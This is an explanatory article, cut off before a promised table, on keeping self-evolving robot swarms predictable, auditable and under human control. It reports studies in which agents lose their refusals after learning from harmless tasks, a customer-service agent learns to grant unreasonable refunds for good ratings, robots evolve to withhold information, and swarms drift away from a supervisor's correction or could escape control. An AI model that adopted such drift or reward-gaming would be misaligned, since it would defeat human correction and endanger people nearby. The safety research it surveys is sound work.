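# Keeping swarms of self-evolving robots predictable, auditable and under human control

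## What a swarm of self-changing robots is, and what is asked of it

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate mainly through local sensing and messages, without one computer directing every move. Traditionally, engineers write the robots' software before a mission, and the robots run it unchanged. Robots in a self-evolving swarm would keep changing their own software, and sometimes their bodies, after deployment. Nobody has built a complete system of this kind, but parts of it exist, and researchers have begun to ask how people could keep such a swarm predictable, auditable and under human control.

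Suppose 200 wheeled robots carry shelves around a warehouse. Each robot is an embodied agent, an AI system that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. Each runs a controller, the program or learned model that turns its sensor readings into actions such as steering and braking. Neighbouring robots exchange short messages to settle which goes first at a crossing. After every shift, each robot learns from its own trips. A robot that spent the week near the loading bay, where people walk about, now brakes early, while one that worked in an empty back corridor now takes corners more tightly. An update is any change like these that a robot makes to itself after deployment.

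Several dozen robots have separately learned to avoid the main aisle at ten in the morning. They all take the same side aisle, which runs past a fire door, and by a quarter past ten they have blocked the aisle. Each detour would have passed a test on a single robot. The jam is emergent behaviour, which means that it arises from the robots' interactions and isn't contained in any single robot's program.

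The example is hypothetical, but its setting is ordinary. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon warehouses. The two most promising models for predicting those movements both account for how nearby robots interact. HTX, a Singaporean government technology agency, reports that a Fraunhofer institute in Germany has successfully tested swarm vehicles for sorting and transporting goods.

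Designers want emergence in a swarm, although it is a bug in a conventional machine, as Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*. Engineers cannot simply remove it, because it lets the robots reorganise themselves when some of them fail. But designers can program only the individual robot. According to *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), conventional methods are enough to specify the properties of one robot, while the behaviour of the swarm depends on how the robots interact with each other and with their surroundings. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, treat this gap between individual program and swarm behaviour, known as the micro–macro link problem, as central to swarm design. The gap presumably widens when robots change themselves, because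 the program the designers studied is no longer the one running.

### Changing behaviour, and changing what produces it

*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes self-evolving systems from adaptive ones. An adaptive system adjusts its behaviour within a given design by tuning its model's parameters. A self-evolving system changes what produces the behaviour, which may be its memory, tasks, model structure or body. A warehouse robot that learns to brake 20 centimetres earlier on a dusty floor has adapted. If it also starts to revise the standard by which it grades its own trips, and then trains on the trips that score well, it has begun to evolve.

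The distinction between parameter tuning and deeper kinds of self-change is less clear in practice than on paper. A neural network can behave very differently after its parameters change, even if its architecture stays the same, so a safety engineer who tested the old version has to worry about both kinds of change. The distinction still matters for reading the evidence, because a result about parameter tuning can be extended to deeper self-change only by inference.

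Feng and colleagues divide self-evolution into five software components and one hardware component. For each, the table gives an invented warehouse example and their view of how far research has progressed.

| Component | What changes | Warehouse example | State of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory self-updating | What the robot keeps, revises or discards from its experience | It deletes its record of an aisle that builders have since moved | Relatively feasible; stale memories can still mislead |
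| Task self-switching | What the robot is trying to achieve | It stops fetching shelves and starts clearing fallen boxes | Harder; risks include goal drift and unsafe tasks |
| Environment self-prediction | Its model of the world around it | It learns that the loading bay fills up at four o'clock | Relatively feasible; long-range prediction is weak |
| Embodiment self-adaptation | Its software's picture of its own body | It detects that a worn wheel pulls left, and corrects for it | Feasible in part, for example in calibration and damage recovery |
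| Model self-evolution | The design of the model, its training method and its measures of success | It adds a new module for wet floors | The least mature of the components |
| Physical embodiment evolution | The hardware itself | It swaps its lifting fork for a gripper | Robots can rearrange or exchange parts; fundamentally new hardware designs remain largely out of reach |

A change in one component can set off changes in the others. In the scheme that Feng and colleagues propose, when a robot detects that its body no longer behaves as expected, it first revises its predictions of how its body and surroundings interact. It then prioritizes memories that suit its present body, filters out tasks it can no longer do, and may go on to alter its model. If software changes are not enough, the mismatch can trigger a hardware change, which calls for new software. A worn wheel could therefore lead,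 some weeks later, to a robot that no longer accepts heavy shelves, and a technician who saw only that last step would have a hard time tracing it back to the wheel.

All this is a research programme. Feng and colleagues state that no existing system closes the whole loop, with all five software components and the hardware evolving together on their own. They consider the studies they review partial realisations. Several of those studies concern software agents that browse the web or operate graphical interfaces and have no body. Their roadmap includes a verifier that checks the risk and cost of an update before the robot adopts it.

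The paper names three needs for future work. First, self-evolution has to be controllable, with limits on individual actions (collisions, energy use), thresholds and budgets for software changes, and a separation between the fast loop that drives the robot and the slower process that modifies it. Second, it has to be trustworthy, with tests in simulation and on real hardware, logs of every software and hardware change, rollback to an earlier safe version, and human approval for high-risk changes. Third, it has to work at the level of the swarm, where robots would share experience and divide up roles, and where collective verification would have to catch local changes that make the whole swarm unsafe. The paper spends only one paragraph on swarms and gives no method for collective verification.

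### Predictable, auditable and under human control

The needs that Feng and colleagues list overlap a good deal. They put risk bounds under "controllable" and human approval under "trustworthy", though most people would count approval as a form of control. It is easier to test a swarm against three separate demands.

A swarm is *predictable* if its behaviour stays within bounds people stated beforehand. Nobody has to forecast each robot's path. In the warehouse, the bounds might be that no robot moves faster than walking pace near a person and that at most six robots stand in the aisle by the fire door at once. A swarm is *auditable* if someone can reconstruct afterwards what changed, when, and why. It is *under human control* if people can direct, correct and stop it. BSI, the British standards body, describes controllability for AI systems in similar terms. It says designers should identify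 the points at which an outsider can observe the system's state and those at which control can pass to a human or another external agent.

Each demand applies both to individual robots and to the swarm. Winfield and colleagues build on a checklist of ten questions by Edmund Hunt and Sabine Hauert that keeps these two levels apart. One question is whether individual robots can cause physical harm, and a separate one is whether the swarm's emergent behaviour can. Two other questions come close to the second and third demands: whether there is a way to analyse swarm failures, and whether users can interact with the swarm to prevent unwanted behaviour. Winfield and colleagues class both as questions about the swarm as a whole.

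A swarm can satisfy one demand and fail another. Suppose the warehouse robots keep within both bounds for six months, but each robot overwrites its old controller every night and keeps no copy. Then deliveries from one storage zone slow by a third. Nothing unsafe has happened, and the swarm has been predictable in the sense defined above. But nobody can find out why the deliveries slowed, because the old controllers are gone.

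A swarm can be auditable and still break its bounds. Suppose every robot keeps a perfect log that records each update with the sensor data that prompted it. On Monday at ten the detours coincide and the robots still block the fire door. Investigators trace the jam to 43 updates over the previous fortnight, each of them harmless alone.

Human control can also fail less noticeably. Suppose a supervisor tells the robots to stay out of the side aisle, and at first they do. But they keep learning from trip times, and the side aisle is still the quicker route, so over the next three weeks they gradually return to it, never more than six at a time. Engineers call this gradual movement away from tested or intended behaviour "drift". The robots have stayed within both original bounds and the log is complete, but they no longer follow the supervisor's correction. In the opposite case, a stop button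 reliably halts all 200 robots. This gives the supervisor real power in an emergency, but she does not know what the robots will do once she switches them back on.

### Where the field stands in 2026

Swarms have only recently begun to leave the laboratory. In 2024, Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial deployments, although research projects had demonstrated swarms in a range of applications.

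Robots that learn on the job are further along, but the large experiments use centrally trained fleets. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots sent their attempts at a task to a central system. The system compared the moments before each failure with similar moments in successful attempts, and trained one shared controller to imitate what the successful robots had done. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Learning while Deploying*, with 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and reached an average success rate of 95%. Their robots learned from human interventions as well as from their own attempts.

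Both fleets tune the parameters of one model and send the result back to every robot, so they are adaptive in the sense that Feng and colleagues use, not self-evolving swarms. Robots in the 96-robot system may run different versions of the policy at once, but every version comes from one source, where an engineer could in principle test it before release. The warehouse swarm has no such source. If each of its 200 robots makes one update a day, the swarm produces 200 new controllers daily that nobody has tried together. Even if each robot had only an old and a new version to choose from, there would be 2^200 possible combinations, or about 10^60. A swarm could also learn with no centre at all, for instance through embodied evolution, where robots exchange, select and vary controllers among themselves as they work.

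Researchers are also changing their idea of what a swarm is. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, a keynote at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May, Hauert (2026) argued for moving beyond large collectives of simple, identical robots that rely only on local sensing and interaction. She described swarms of specialised robots that use recent AI, perceive their surroundings in more detail and share information across most or all of the group. She also called for systematic ways to engineer emergent behaviour so that people can design, monitor, control and validate it. Wider communication would probably make it easier for a supervisor to reach every robot, but also for a bad update to spread to all of them.

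Strobel and colleagues propose one way this could happen. Robots would carry a foundation model, a neural network of the kind behind chatbots, trained on very large datasets, and use it to write new control code during a mission. In their example, a robot photographs a loose bolt and tries to call a function for handling it. The function does not exist, so the model writes it and distributes it to the swarm. The proposal appears in a viewpoint article, and no experiment tested this example, but it is closer to a self-evolving swarm than either of the learning fleets. Strobel and colleagues concede that people cannot directly verify controllers that robots write or modify during deployment, and they warn that in the worst case such swarms could escape human control. One compromise they suggest is to prepare templates in advance and let the robots vary only a few parameters.

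The University of Pennsylvania's *A New Swarm AI Project Takes on Safety at Scale* (2026) announced in March a three-year collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University and the National University of Singapore on safety guarantees for groups of AI-equipped robots. Rahul Mangharam, who leads the project, wants to build provable guarantees into the algorithms from the start, covering both collisions between machines and decisions that could harm people. The algorithms will be tested in contests between teams, from 10 robots against 10 up to 300 against 1,000, where robots must infer what others intend and coordinate without central control. Carnegie Mellon will concentrate on large physical demonstrations, Singapore on algorithms and Penn on the foundations of safe distributed decision-making. HTX sponsors the project, and ST Engineering is a partner. The announcement reports no results yet,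 and its stated topics do not include robots that rewrite their own controllers. If the team proves an algorithm safe, the proof would apply to a self-evolving swarm only while its robots kept running that algorithm, or if the proof also covered the changes they were allowed to make.

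## How the robots learn, and how learning can weaken safe behaviour

A test or proof of a self-changing robot's behaviour is useful only if someone knows what changes the robot can make, and that depends on how it learns. Researchers have studied two learning methods in some depth. One is embodied evolution. In the other, agents built on large language models store records of past episodes and reread them before acting. Either method can lead a robot away from what its designers wanted, even if nobody attacks it and every task it learns from is harmless.

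### Evolution on board the robots

Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, define embodied evolution by three features. No central authority picks the controllers that survive, the controllers change while the robots go about their work, and at least two robots evolve side by side in the same environment. Each robot runs its own copy of the same loop, and nothing synchronises the copies. In the warehouse, the loop might go like this:

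1. The robot drives around with its active controller. A list of numbers, the genome, determines how this controller behaves. In a neural network, these numbers are usually the connection weights.
2. The robot scores itself as it works, for instance by counting delivered shelves and subtracting collisions.
3. When another robot comes within radio range, the two exchange genomes, often with their scores attached.
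4. After a set time, or when a virtual energy budget runs out, the robot picks one or more parents from the genomes it has collected. It usually favours those with high scores.
5. It makes a new genome by combining the parents or by changing some of the numbers at random.
6. The new controller takes over the wheels, and in most versions the robot discards the old one. Then the loop starts again.

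Each robot starts a trial wherever the last one ended, so a controller that takes over in a jammed corner will score worse than the same controller in an empty aisle. Such luck tends to average out over many trials, and some systems speed this up by giving promising controllers a second trial and preferring those that score well consistently. Even so, any single update may make the controller worse.

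Three experiments show that the loop works on real robots. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) built the first working example with eight small robots that had to find a lamp. Each robot kept a virtual energy level that rose when it reached the lamp, and robots with more energy broadcast their genomes more often. The evolved controllers did better than the researchers' hand-designed one.

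In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2019) gave their robots enough computing power to run simulations on board. In less than 15 minutes, the swarm evolved controllers for pushing a frisbee across an arena and began using them on the real robots. These controllers were behaviour trees, branching structures of conditions and actions that a person can read. Because the candidates competed in simulation, a bad one could not cause physical damage before selection removed it.

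In *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots*, Ben Zion and colleagues (2023) worked with up to 64 physical robots and up to 8,192 simulated ones. Each physical robot wore a 3D-printed shell that made it turn in a particular way when something pushed it. The robots learned to move towards light as a group, and collisions helped by giving them more chances to exchange what they had learned.

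All three were learning swarms, and their tasks were simple. Bredeche and colleagues judged that the tasks solved with embodied evolution by 2018 were too simple to be of much practical interest. They also found little research on whether a swarm keeps adapting when its goals or surroundings change. Such adaptation is the main reason for letting robots evolve after deployment.

### Spreading well and working well

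A genome can spread only if the robot that carries it meets other robots. Suppose a warehouse robot's controller makes it circle the busiest crossing all day. The robot delivers almost nothing, but it passes its genome to dozens of others. Selection in a swarm therefore depends on both the score the designers wrote and how many other robots each robot meets, which the designers may not have thought about.

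*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) separated the two in a simulated learning swarm. The arena held 100 robots, 150 green pucks and 150 red pucks, and a new puck appeared whenever a robot picked one up. Each robot drove for about 2,000 time steps, broadcasting its genome to stationary robots within about nine body lengths. It then stood still for 200 steps and collected genomes from robots that passed. Finally, it chose one of these genomes, changed it slightly at random and started driving again. In the main version, robots favoured genomes whose carriers had gathered many pucks, while in the control version they chose at random. The main experiment had 64 runs of a million time steps each.

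Both versions became equally good at spreading genomes, at about 40 transmissions per 1,000 time steps. But the control robots collected far fewer pucks, and only by running over them by chance. An engineer who monitored only how far the robots travelled and how often they exchanged controllers might have thought the control swarm was doing well, even though it had not adapted to the task.

In the main version, the robots first evolved to travel far and then to gather pucks. These goals did not conflict, since a robot that travels far meets more robots and finds more pucks. Watson's experiment had no conflict either, because every robot had to find the same target and so met the others there. In *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk (2015) then simulated cases where the goals do conflict. According to the summary in *An investigation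 of environmental influence on the benefits of adaptation mechanisms*, strong selection for the task can outweigh selection by the environment. Designers can therefore counteract that environmental selection, provided that their score captures what they want.

A second experiment by Haasdijk and colleagues shows that this is harder than it sounds. The more evenly a robot mixed the two colours of puck, the slower it was made to drive. A robot that gathered only green pucks drove at full speed, while one that gathered equal numbers of each colour drove at half speed. In most runs, nearly the whole swarm then settled on one colour and ignored the other. Each robot was doing well by its own count, but the user wanted both colours.

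The researchers countered this with an exchange rate, which made a puck of the scarcer colour count for more when a robot compared the genomes it had received. The exchange rate restored a rough balance in the swarm, but it failed when the researchers raised the penalty so far that robots had to specialise completely.

The underlying difficulty is that each robot scores its own performance rather than its contribution to the group, as in every study with a task that Bredeche and colleagues reviewed. If every robot heads for the largest food patch, for example, each makes a reasonable choice, but the group may bring home less food than if they had spread out. The Shapley value, from game theory, measures each member's contribution exactly, but calculating it requires replaying the same events with different members present, which is possible in simulation but not in a working warehouse. *Signalling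 and social learning in swarms of robots*, a 2025 article, states that, in general, the more closely a robot's own interest matches the welfare of the group, the better the swarm does what its user wants.

### Robots that evolved to withhold information

A mismatch between individual and group interest can also affect what robots signal to each other. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see.

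At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying there, more blue light came from the food corner, and other robots began to steer towards the light. But only eight of the ten robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Robots that lit up while feeding attracted competitors, lost points and left fewer descendants, so the flashing near food declined.

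The information in the blue light peaked at generation 16 and fell sharply until generation 46. In the last ten of the 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food. But the information did not fall to zero. Once the light had become a poor guide, the other robots responded to it less, so flashing put a robot at less of a disadvantage and selection against it weakened. The population remained mixed, and 11.2% of the robots still flashed more than half the time they were near food.

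The robots evolved offline. After each generation, a central program bred the next one from the best-scoring 20% of robots from 100 groups, and no robot changed its controller during a trial. The result therefore shows what individual scoring can select for, but not that this has happened in a working swarm. By inference, a self-evolving swarm could have the same problem wherever its members compete. If warehouse robots competed for charging points and each scored only its own deliveries, they might evolve to stop announcing free chargers without anyone programming them to. A supervisor who relied on those announcements would lose information too. The evolved population was also mixed, so tests on a handful of robots would have given a poor picture of the rest.

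### Learning from stored episodes

An agent built on a language model can change its behaviour without evolution or any change to the model's weights. After each task, it writes and stores a short lesson about what happened. When a new task arrives, it looks up the most relevant lessons and adds them to its prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The agent then behaves differently because the model's input has changed. Feng and colleagues classify this as memory self-updating.

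*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a self-evolving agent becomes less safe when it learns only from harmless tasks. The household part of the study used SafeAgentBench, a set of instructions for agents that plan actions in a simulated home. Each agent gathered experience from 269 harmless tasks. The researchers then gave it 269 hazardous instructions, which could cause fire, electric shock or breakage, and counted how often it complied, with GPT-4o as the judge.

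The experiments used two kinds of memory. The fixed memory contained procedures extracted in advance from the harmless tasks. The growing memory added lessons from the agent's failures and successes as it worked. The agent retrieved the three most relevant entries at each step. The table gives the percentage of hazardous instructions that led to unsafe behaviour. Its last column reports a control experiment on five of the seven models.

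| Model | No memory | Fixed memory | Growing memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4 | 29.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

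With the fixed memory, all seven models became less safe. For GPT-4o, the increase from 21.2% to 29.0% amounts to 21 more instructions out of 269. Some of the differences are small (nine instructions for Qwen3-235B), but chance is unlikely to have moved all seven in the same direction. All seven also got worse on two sets of web tasks. With the growing memory, unsafe compliance rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps on web tasks, Qwen3-32B went from about 52% to over 55%.

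Language models sometimes get worse when their prompts get longer, whatever the extra text contains. To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the retrieved lessons and lengthened the agent's standing instructions by the same amount. Unsafe compliance stayed near its original level, which shows that length alone was not responsible and points to the content of the lessons as the cause. The control was not entirely neutral, because the added text included clarifications and constraints. That may be why two of the models became slightly safer than they had been with no memory.

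For example, in one prompt the task is to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. The retrieved lessons are to concentrate on the main goal, to find the target object before acting on it, and not to worry about unnecessary steps as long as the main ones succeed. This is sensible advice for tidying a bedroom, but it is all about getting things done and doesn't cover when to refuse a task.

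Zhao and colleagues also had annotators examine the cases where the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o in the simulated home, 52.9% of these cases came from lessons about actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. Another 20.6% came from lessons about general routines, such as "open, then place". In the remaining 26.5%, the lesson mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly. Without the lesson, the agent had failed to produce a usable plan, and the test had counted this failure as safe. These formatting cases made up between 18% and 39% of the total across the seven models. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence, although the resulting behaviour is still unsafe.

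Agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons at a time behaved less safely than those that retrieved one or three, even though each lesson was harmless on its own.

One remedy is to store refusals as well. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled what the agents remembered about them. When GPT-4o, working on web tasks, remembered only successful attempts at harmful tasks, its safety kept falling. When it also remembered refusals, most of the increase in unsafe behaviour disappeared, but it completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. Similarly, a warehouse robot that remembers stopping a pallet because someone was standing behind it might begin to stop every pallet.

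### Changes to models, tools and workflows

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four parts of software agents that can change as the agents learn: the model, the memory, the tools an agent writes or downloads, and the workflow, meaning how it orders and combines its steps. They found unsafe changes in all four.

Some models set themselves coding or planning problems and trained on the results, and all of them scored lower on safety tests afterwards. In two such models followed over 200 training steps, their scores fell gradually. After self-training, an agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

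Memory could cause larger and more sudden changes. One coding agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary programming tasks. In another test, a simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds and would have passed a safety check at round 50, but became unsafe at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

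Agents that wrote their own tools and later reused them behaved unsafely in 65.5% of test cases, averaged over eight models. Some tools had security flaws from the start. Others were sound, but the agent used them where extra checks were needed. Agents were even worse at handling downloaded tools. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most cautious of six models rejected only 7.28% of the copies.

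The workflow experiment comes closest to the problem of swarms. An optimiser rearranged an agent's steps to make it better at programming, without changing the model. The resulting workflow generated three answers separately and then chose one. The selection step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which are usually more harmful when the request is harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The arrangement had become less safe even though none of its parts had, much as with the warehouse detours past the fire door.

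Simple fixes helped to varying degrees. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%. A warning to check downloaded projects for danger raised the best rejection rate to 69.0%. A similar instruction brought the workflow's refusal rate back only to 13.1%. Where the researchers knew an agent's original level of safety, none of their fixes restored it.

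Before-and-after comparisons like these leave some doubt about the cause, because the same agent can behave differently between runs. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, tried to resolve this doubt by running two copies of each agent, only one of which could change itself. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and other files. They first worked on ordinary tasks and received feedback. The evolving copy could then rewrite its operating instructions, memory handling or tools. Afterwards the researchers prevented it from changing further and gave both copies new tasks that they could complete safely. An AI judge assessed whether a failure could be traced to an earlier self-change.

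The evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) in ways that the judge attributed to self-evolution, while their unchanging twins failed none. This overstates the difference, because the search procedure was designed to find tests that the evolving agent would fail and its twin would pass. A fairer comparison includes every candidate test that the search tried: the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanging ones failed 833 (24%). That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but these rates do not estimate everyday risk, because the search was still aimed at finding failures.

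The evolving agents were also more useful than their twins, completing 47.2% of the tasks in the 720 tests, compared with 35.7%. Self-written tools and skills led to failures most often, in 55.8% of tests. One agent wrote a tool that blacked out private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. Das and colleagues can attribute a failure to self-evolution as a whole but not to a particular update, because that would require a twin that differs from the evolved agent only in that update.

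### From one agent to a swarm

Nearly all of these measurements concern single agents, and none involved a physical robot. Zhao and colleagues warn that their benchmarks may not capture settings where several agents interact. The results still raise the possibility that, if swarm robots used the same kinds of memory or wrote their own tools, harmless work could make individual robots less safe, even with their underlying models frozen. But the percentages can't be applied directly to a swarm. GPT-4o's 29.0% is a share of instructions, not of robots. If 200 robots shared one memory, they might all comply with the same 78 hazardous instructions and all refuse the other 191. If each had its own memory, some might refuse an instruction that others obeyed, and testing one robot would reveal little about the others.

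Sharing could also strengthen the bias towards action, because a robot can pass on a success when it completes a task but has little to report when it rightly does nothing, unless the system is designed to record refusals. This is an inference from the single-agent results, as is the related worry that one robot's bad lesson could spread to the others.

For populations that learn from each other, there is at least a mathematical theory. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, model a large group of simple robots. Each has a policy, a set of adjustable numbers such as its speed, and a memory that averages what it has recently experienced. It calculates a reward from this memory. When two robots meet, one becomes the teacher and the other copies its policy and its memory. The probability that robot 1 teaches robot 2 is

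p = ½ (1 + tanh[α(R₁ − R₂)])

where R₁ and R₂ are their rewards and α sets how strongly the difference counts. If α is 1 and robot 1 is ahead by 0.5, it teaches in about 73% of meetings. In the other 27%, the worse policy spreads. Small random changes to the policies keep some variety in the group.

From these rules, Jung and colleagues derive how common each policy becomes. If x is the share of robots that use a policy, then, leaving out the random changes,

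rate of change of x = k × (effective reward of the policy − average effective reward) × x

A policy with an above-average reward spreads, and one with a below-average reward dies out. The factor k grows with the number of neighbours within range, so a denser swarm, or one with longer-range radio, learns faster. By the same equation, an unsafe policy that happens to earn a high reward would also spread faster in such a swarm. In this theory, robots that all have the same policy can't learn from each other, and the swarm can improve only through random changes. Keeping the robots identical to make the swarm predictable would therefore limit its learning.

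Designers choose the reward, but the swarm responds to the effective reward, which is the chosen reward averaged over noisy memories. Suppose designers want the robots to average 1 metre per second and penalise the square of any deviation. The effective reward then also falls by the variance of the remembered speed. If that variance is a tenth of the squared speed, so that faster robots have noisier memories, the best policy is about 0.91 metres per second. If faster robots had less noisy memories instead, the swarm would settle above the target. In a warehouse where people walk about, the whole swarm could then drive slightly too fast, even though every robot was learning as its designers intended.

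The numbers in this example are invented, but the shift follows from the theory whenever the amount of noise depends on the policy. Simulations of simple models agreed well with the theory. But the theory assumes that the robots are spread evenly through space and never touch, which is not true of robots queuing at a crossing or of the colliding robots that Ben Zion and colleagues built. Jung and colleagues describe adding collisions as a natural and probably necessary next step.

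## Safety requirements for the swarm as a whole

Robots that each pass their own tests can still be unsafe together, like the ones that blocked the aisle by the warehouse fire door. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that the international standards for industrial and service robots deal with individual robots and do not cover safety properties that emerge at the level of the swarm.

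Some hazards arise only when there are many robots. People can step around one robot parked in front of an exit, but thirty can block it. Winfield and colleagues give the example of courier robots that gather on a road or at a hospital entrance. These robots could keep an ambulance from getting in even if each one is small, slow and avoids touching people.

Robots can also go wrong together because they share an error. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a holiday light show with 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the drones had never received the file with their final flight paths. They rose unevenly, some collided, and many fell. One struck a child in the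 face and chest, causing serious injuries. The pilot let the show continue because pausing it seemed riskier, and the remaining drones landed without further incident.

WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news report on the agency's later findings, reports that the centre of the show was about 5 metres off in the software and its heading was off by about 7 degrees. The flight area ended up about 18 metres closer to the spectators, and several drones crossed paths at take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, two of the 500 drones did not receive the new position. The virtual fence around the show had a margin of 5 metres, although 12 days earlier the company had cut its standard to 1 metre. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site, and found that the company had no formal process for a second person to check critical settings.

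The Orlando drones ran fixed programs, following flight paths from a central system. Inspecting them one at a time would not have revealed the problem, which lay in how their paths fitted together and how the show fitted the site. In a self-evolving swarm, bad behavior learned by many robots could cause a failure like the one that wrong settings caused in Orlando.

### One broken robot can hold back the rest

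Designers often expect a swarm to be robust simply because it has robots to spare. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten small wheeled robots that had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon.

None of these robots can find the beacon alone, because their sensors detect only whether the beacon is visible, not where it is. The robots at the front can see the beacon and block the view of those behind. A robot that sees the beacon keeps slightly more distance from its neighbours than one whose view is blocked. After 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, a robot turns back towards the middle of the group, which it locates from the others' infrared flashes. Together, these rules move the group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute, as long as at least five robots are working.

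A robot that loses all power stops flashing, so the others treat it as an obstacle and steer around it. If only its motors fail, it stands still but keeps flashing. Its neighbours still treat it as part of the group and keep turning back towards it, so it anchors the group.

Bjerknes and Winfield ran each case ten times. The swarm took 387 seconds on average to leave one dead robot behind, not much more than the 328 seconds it would have needed if the failure had not slowed it. With one motor failure it took 879 seconds. The swarm always reached the beacon with two dead robots, but with two motor failures it did so in only six of the ten runs, and sometimes left as many as three healthy robots behind with the broken ones.

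A robot with a bad update would probably be more like the one with dead motors than the one with no power, because it would still send signals and its neighbours would still respond to them. In a learning swarm, it might also share its controller with them.

To estimate how reliability changes with size, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard model in which a system of N parts works as long as at least k of them do. If a robot runs for an average time M before it fails, the chance that it is still working after time t is p = e^(−t/M). The reliability R of the swarm is then

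R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i), summed from i = k to i = N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. They set M at eight hours, based on failure records for 13 robots from three manufacturers. For ten robots of which five must work, R is still above 99% after 100 minutes but falls to about 71% after 300.

This version of the model predicts that extra robots can only help, because it leaves out the time the swarm spends escaping from broken members. The swarm's diameter grows in proportion to √N and its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N, so the time it needs to get away from a robot with failed motors grows in proportion to N, at about 88 seconds per robot in the swarm. More robots then break down during the escape. Based on the trials, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm can cope as long as no more than 10% of its robots have failed. The table applies their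 formula to four swarm sizes.

| Robots | Time to leave a failed robot behind | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Average failures in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 10 | 26 | Almost 0 |

The results agree with the reliabilities that Bjerknes and Winfield report, 0.9 for 20 robots and 0.5 for 40. If each robot ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, the swarm could grow to 70 robots before its reliability fell to 0.9.

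These are rough estimates for a fixed swarm with one way of moving. The 10% limit comes from trials with ten robots and, as Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge, may not hold for larger groups. Robots that work separately, such as those that each sweep their own patch of floor, would not hold each other back in this way. But one counterexample is enough to challenge the assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default, which was Bjerknes and Winfield's aim. They conclude that larger swarms need more reliable robots, an active way of dealing with failed ones, or both.

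### When failures are not independent

The reliability model also assumes that robots fail independently of each other. Suppose that each of 100 robots has a 1% chance per day of adopting an unsafe update, and that one robot's bad luck has no bearing on another's. Each robot gets through the day safely with probability 0.99, and all 100 do so with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one unsafe update is therefore

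1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63% per day. To bring this down to 1%, the engineers would have to cut each robot's own risk to about 0.01%.

Robots that copy each other or learn from the same surroundings are not independent. In the extreme case, all 100 adopt the same lesson each day, so either all of them become unsafe or none do. The daily chance of at least one unsafe update then falls from 63% to 1%, but an unsafe update leaves no safe robots in the swarm.

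Suppose the people in a building can cope with a few misbehaving robots but not with ten at once. The table compares the two extremes with a case in between, where there is a 0.5% chance that a bad lesson reaches every robot and each robot has a separate 0.5% chance of going wrong by itself.

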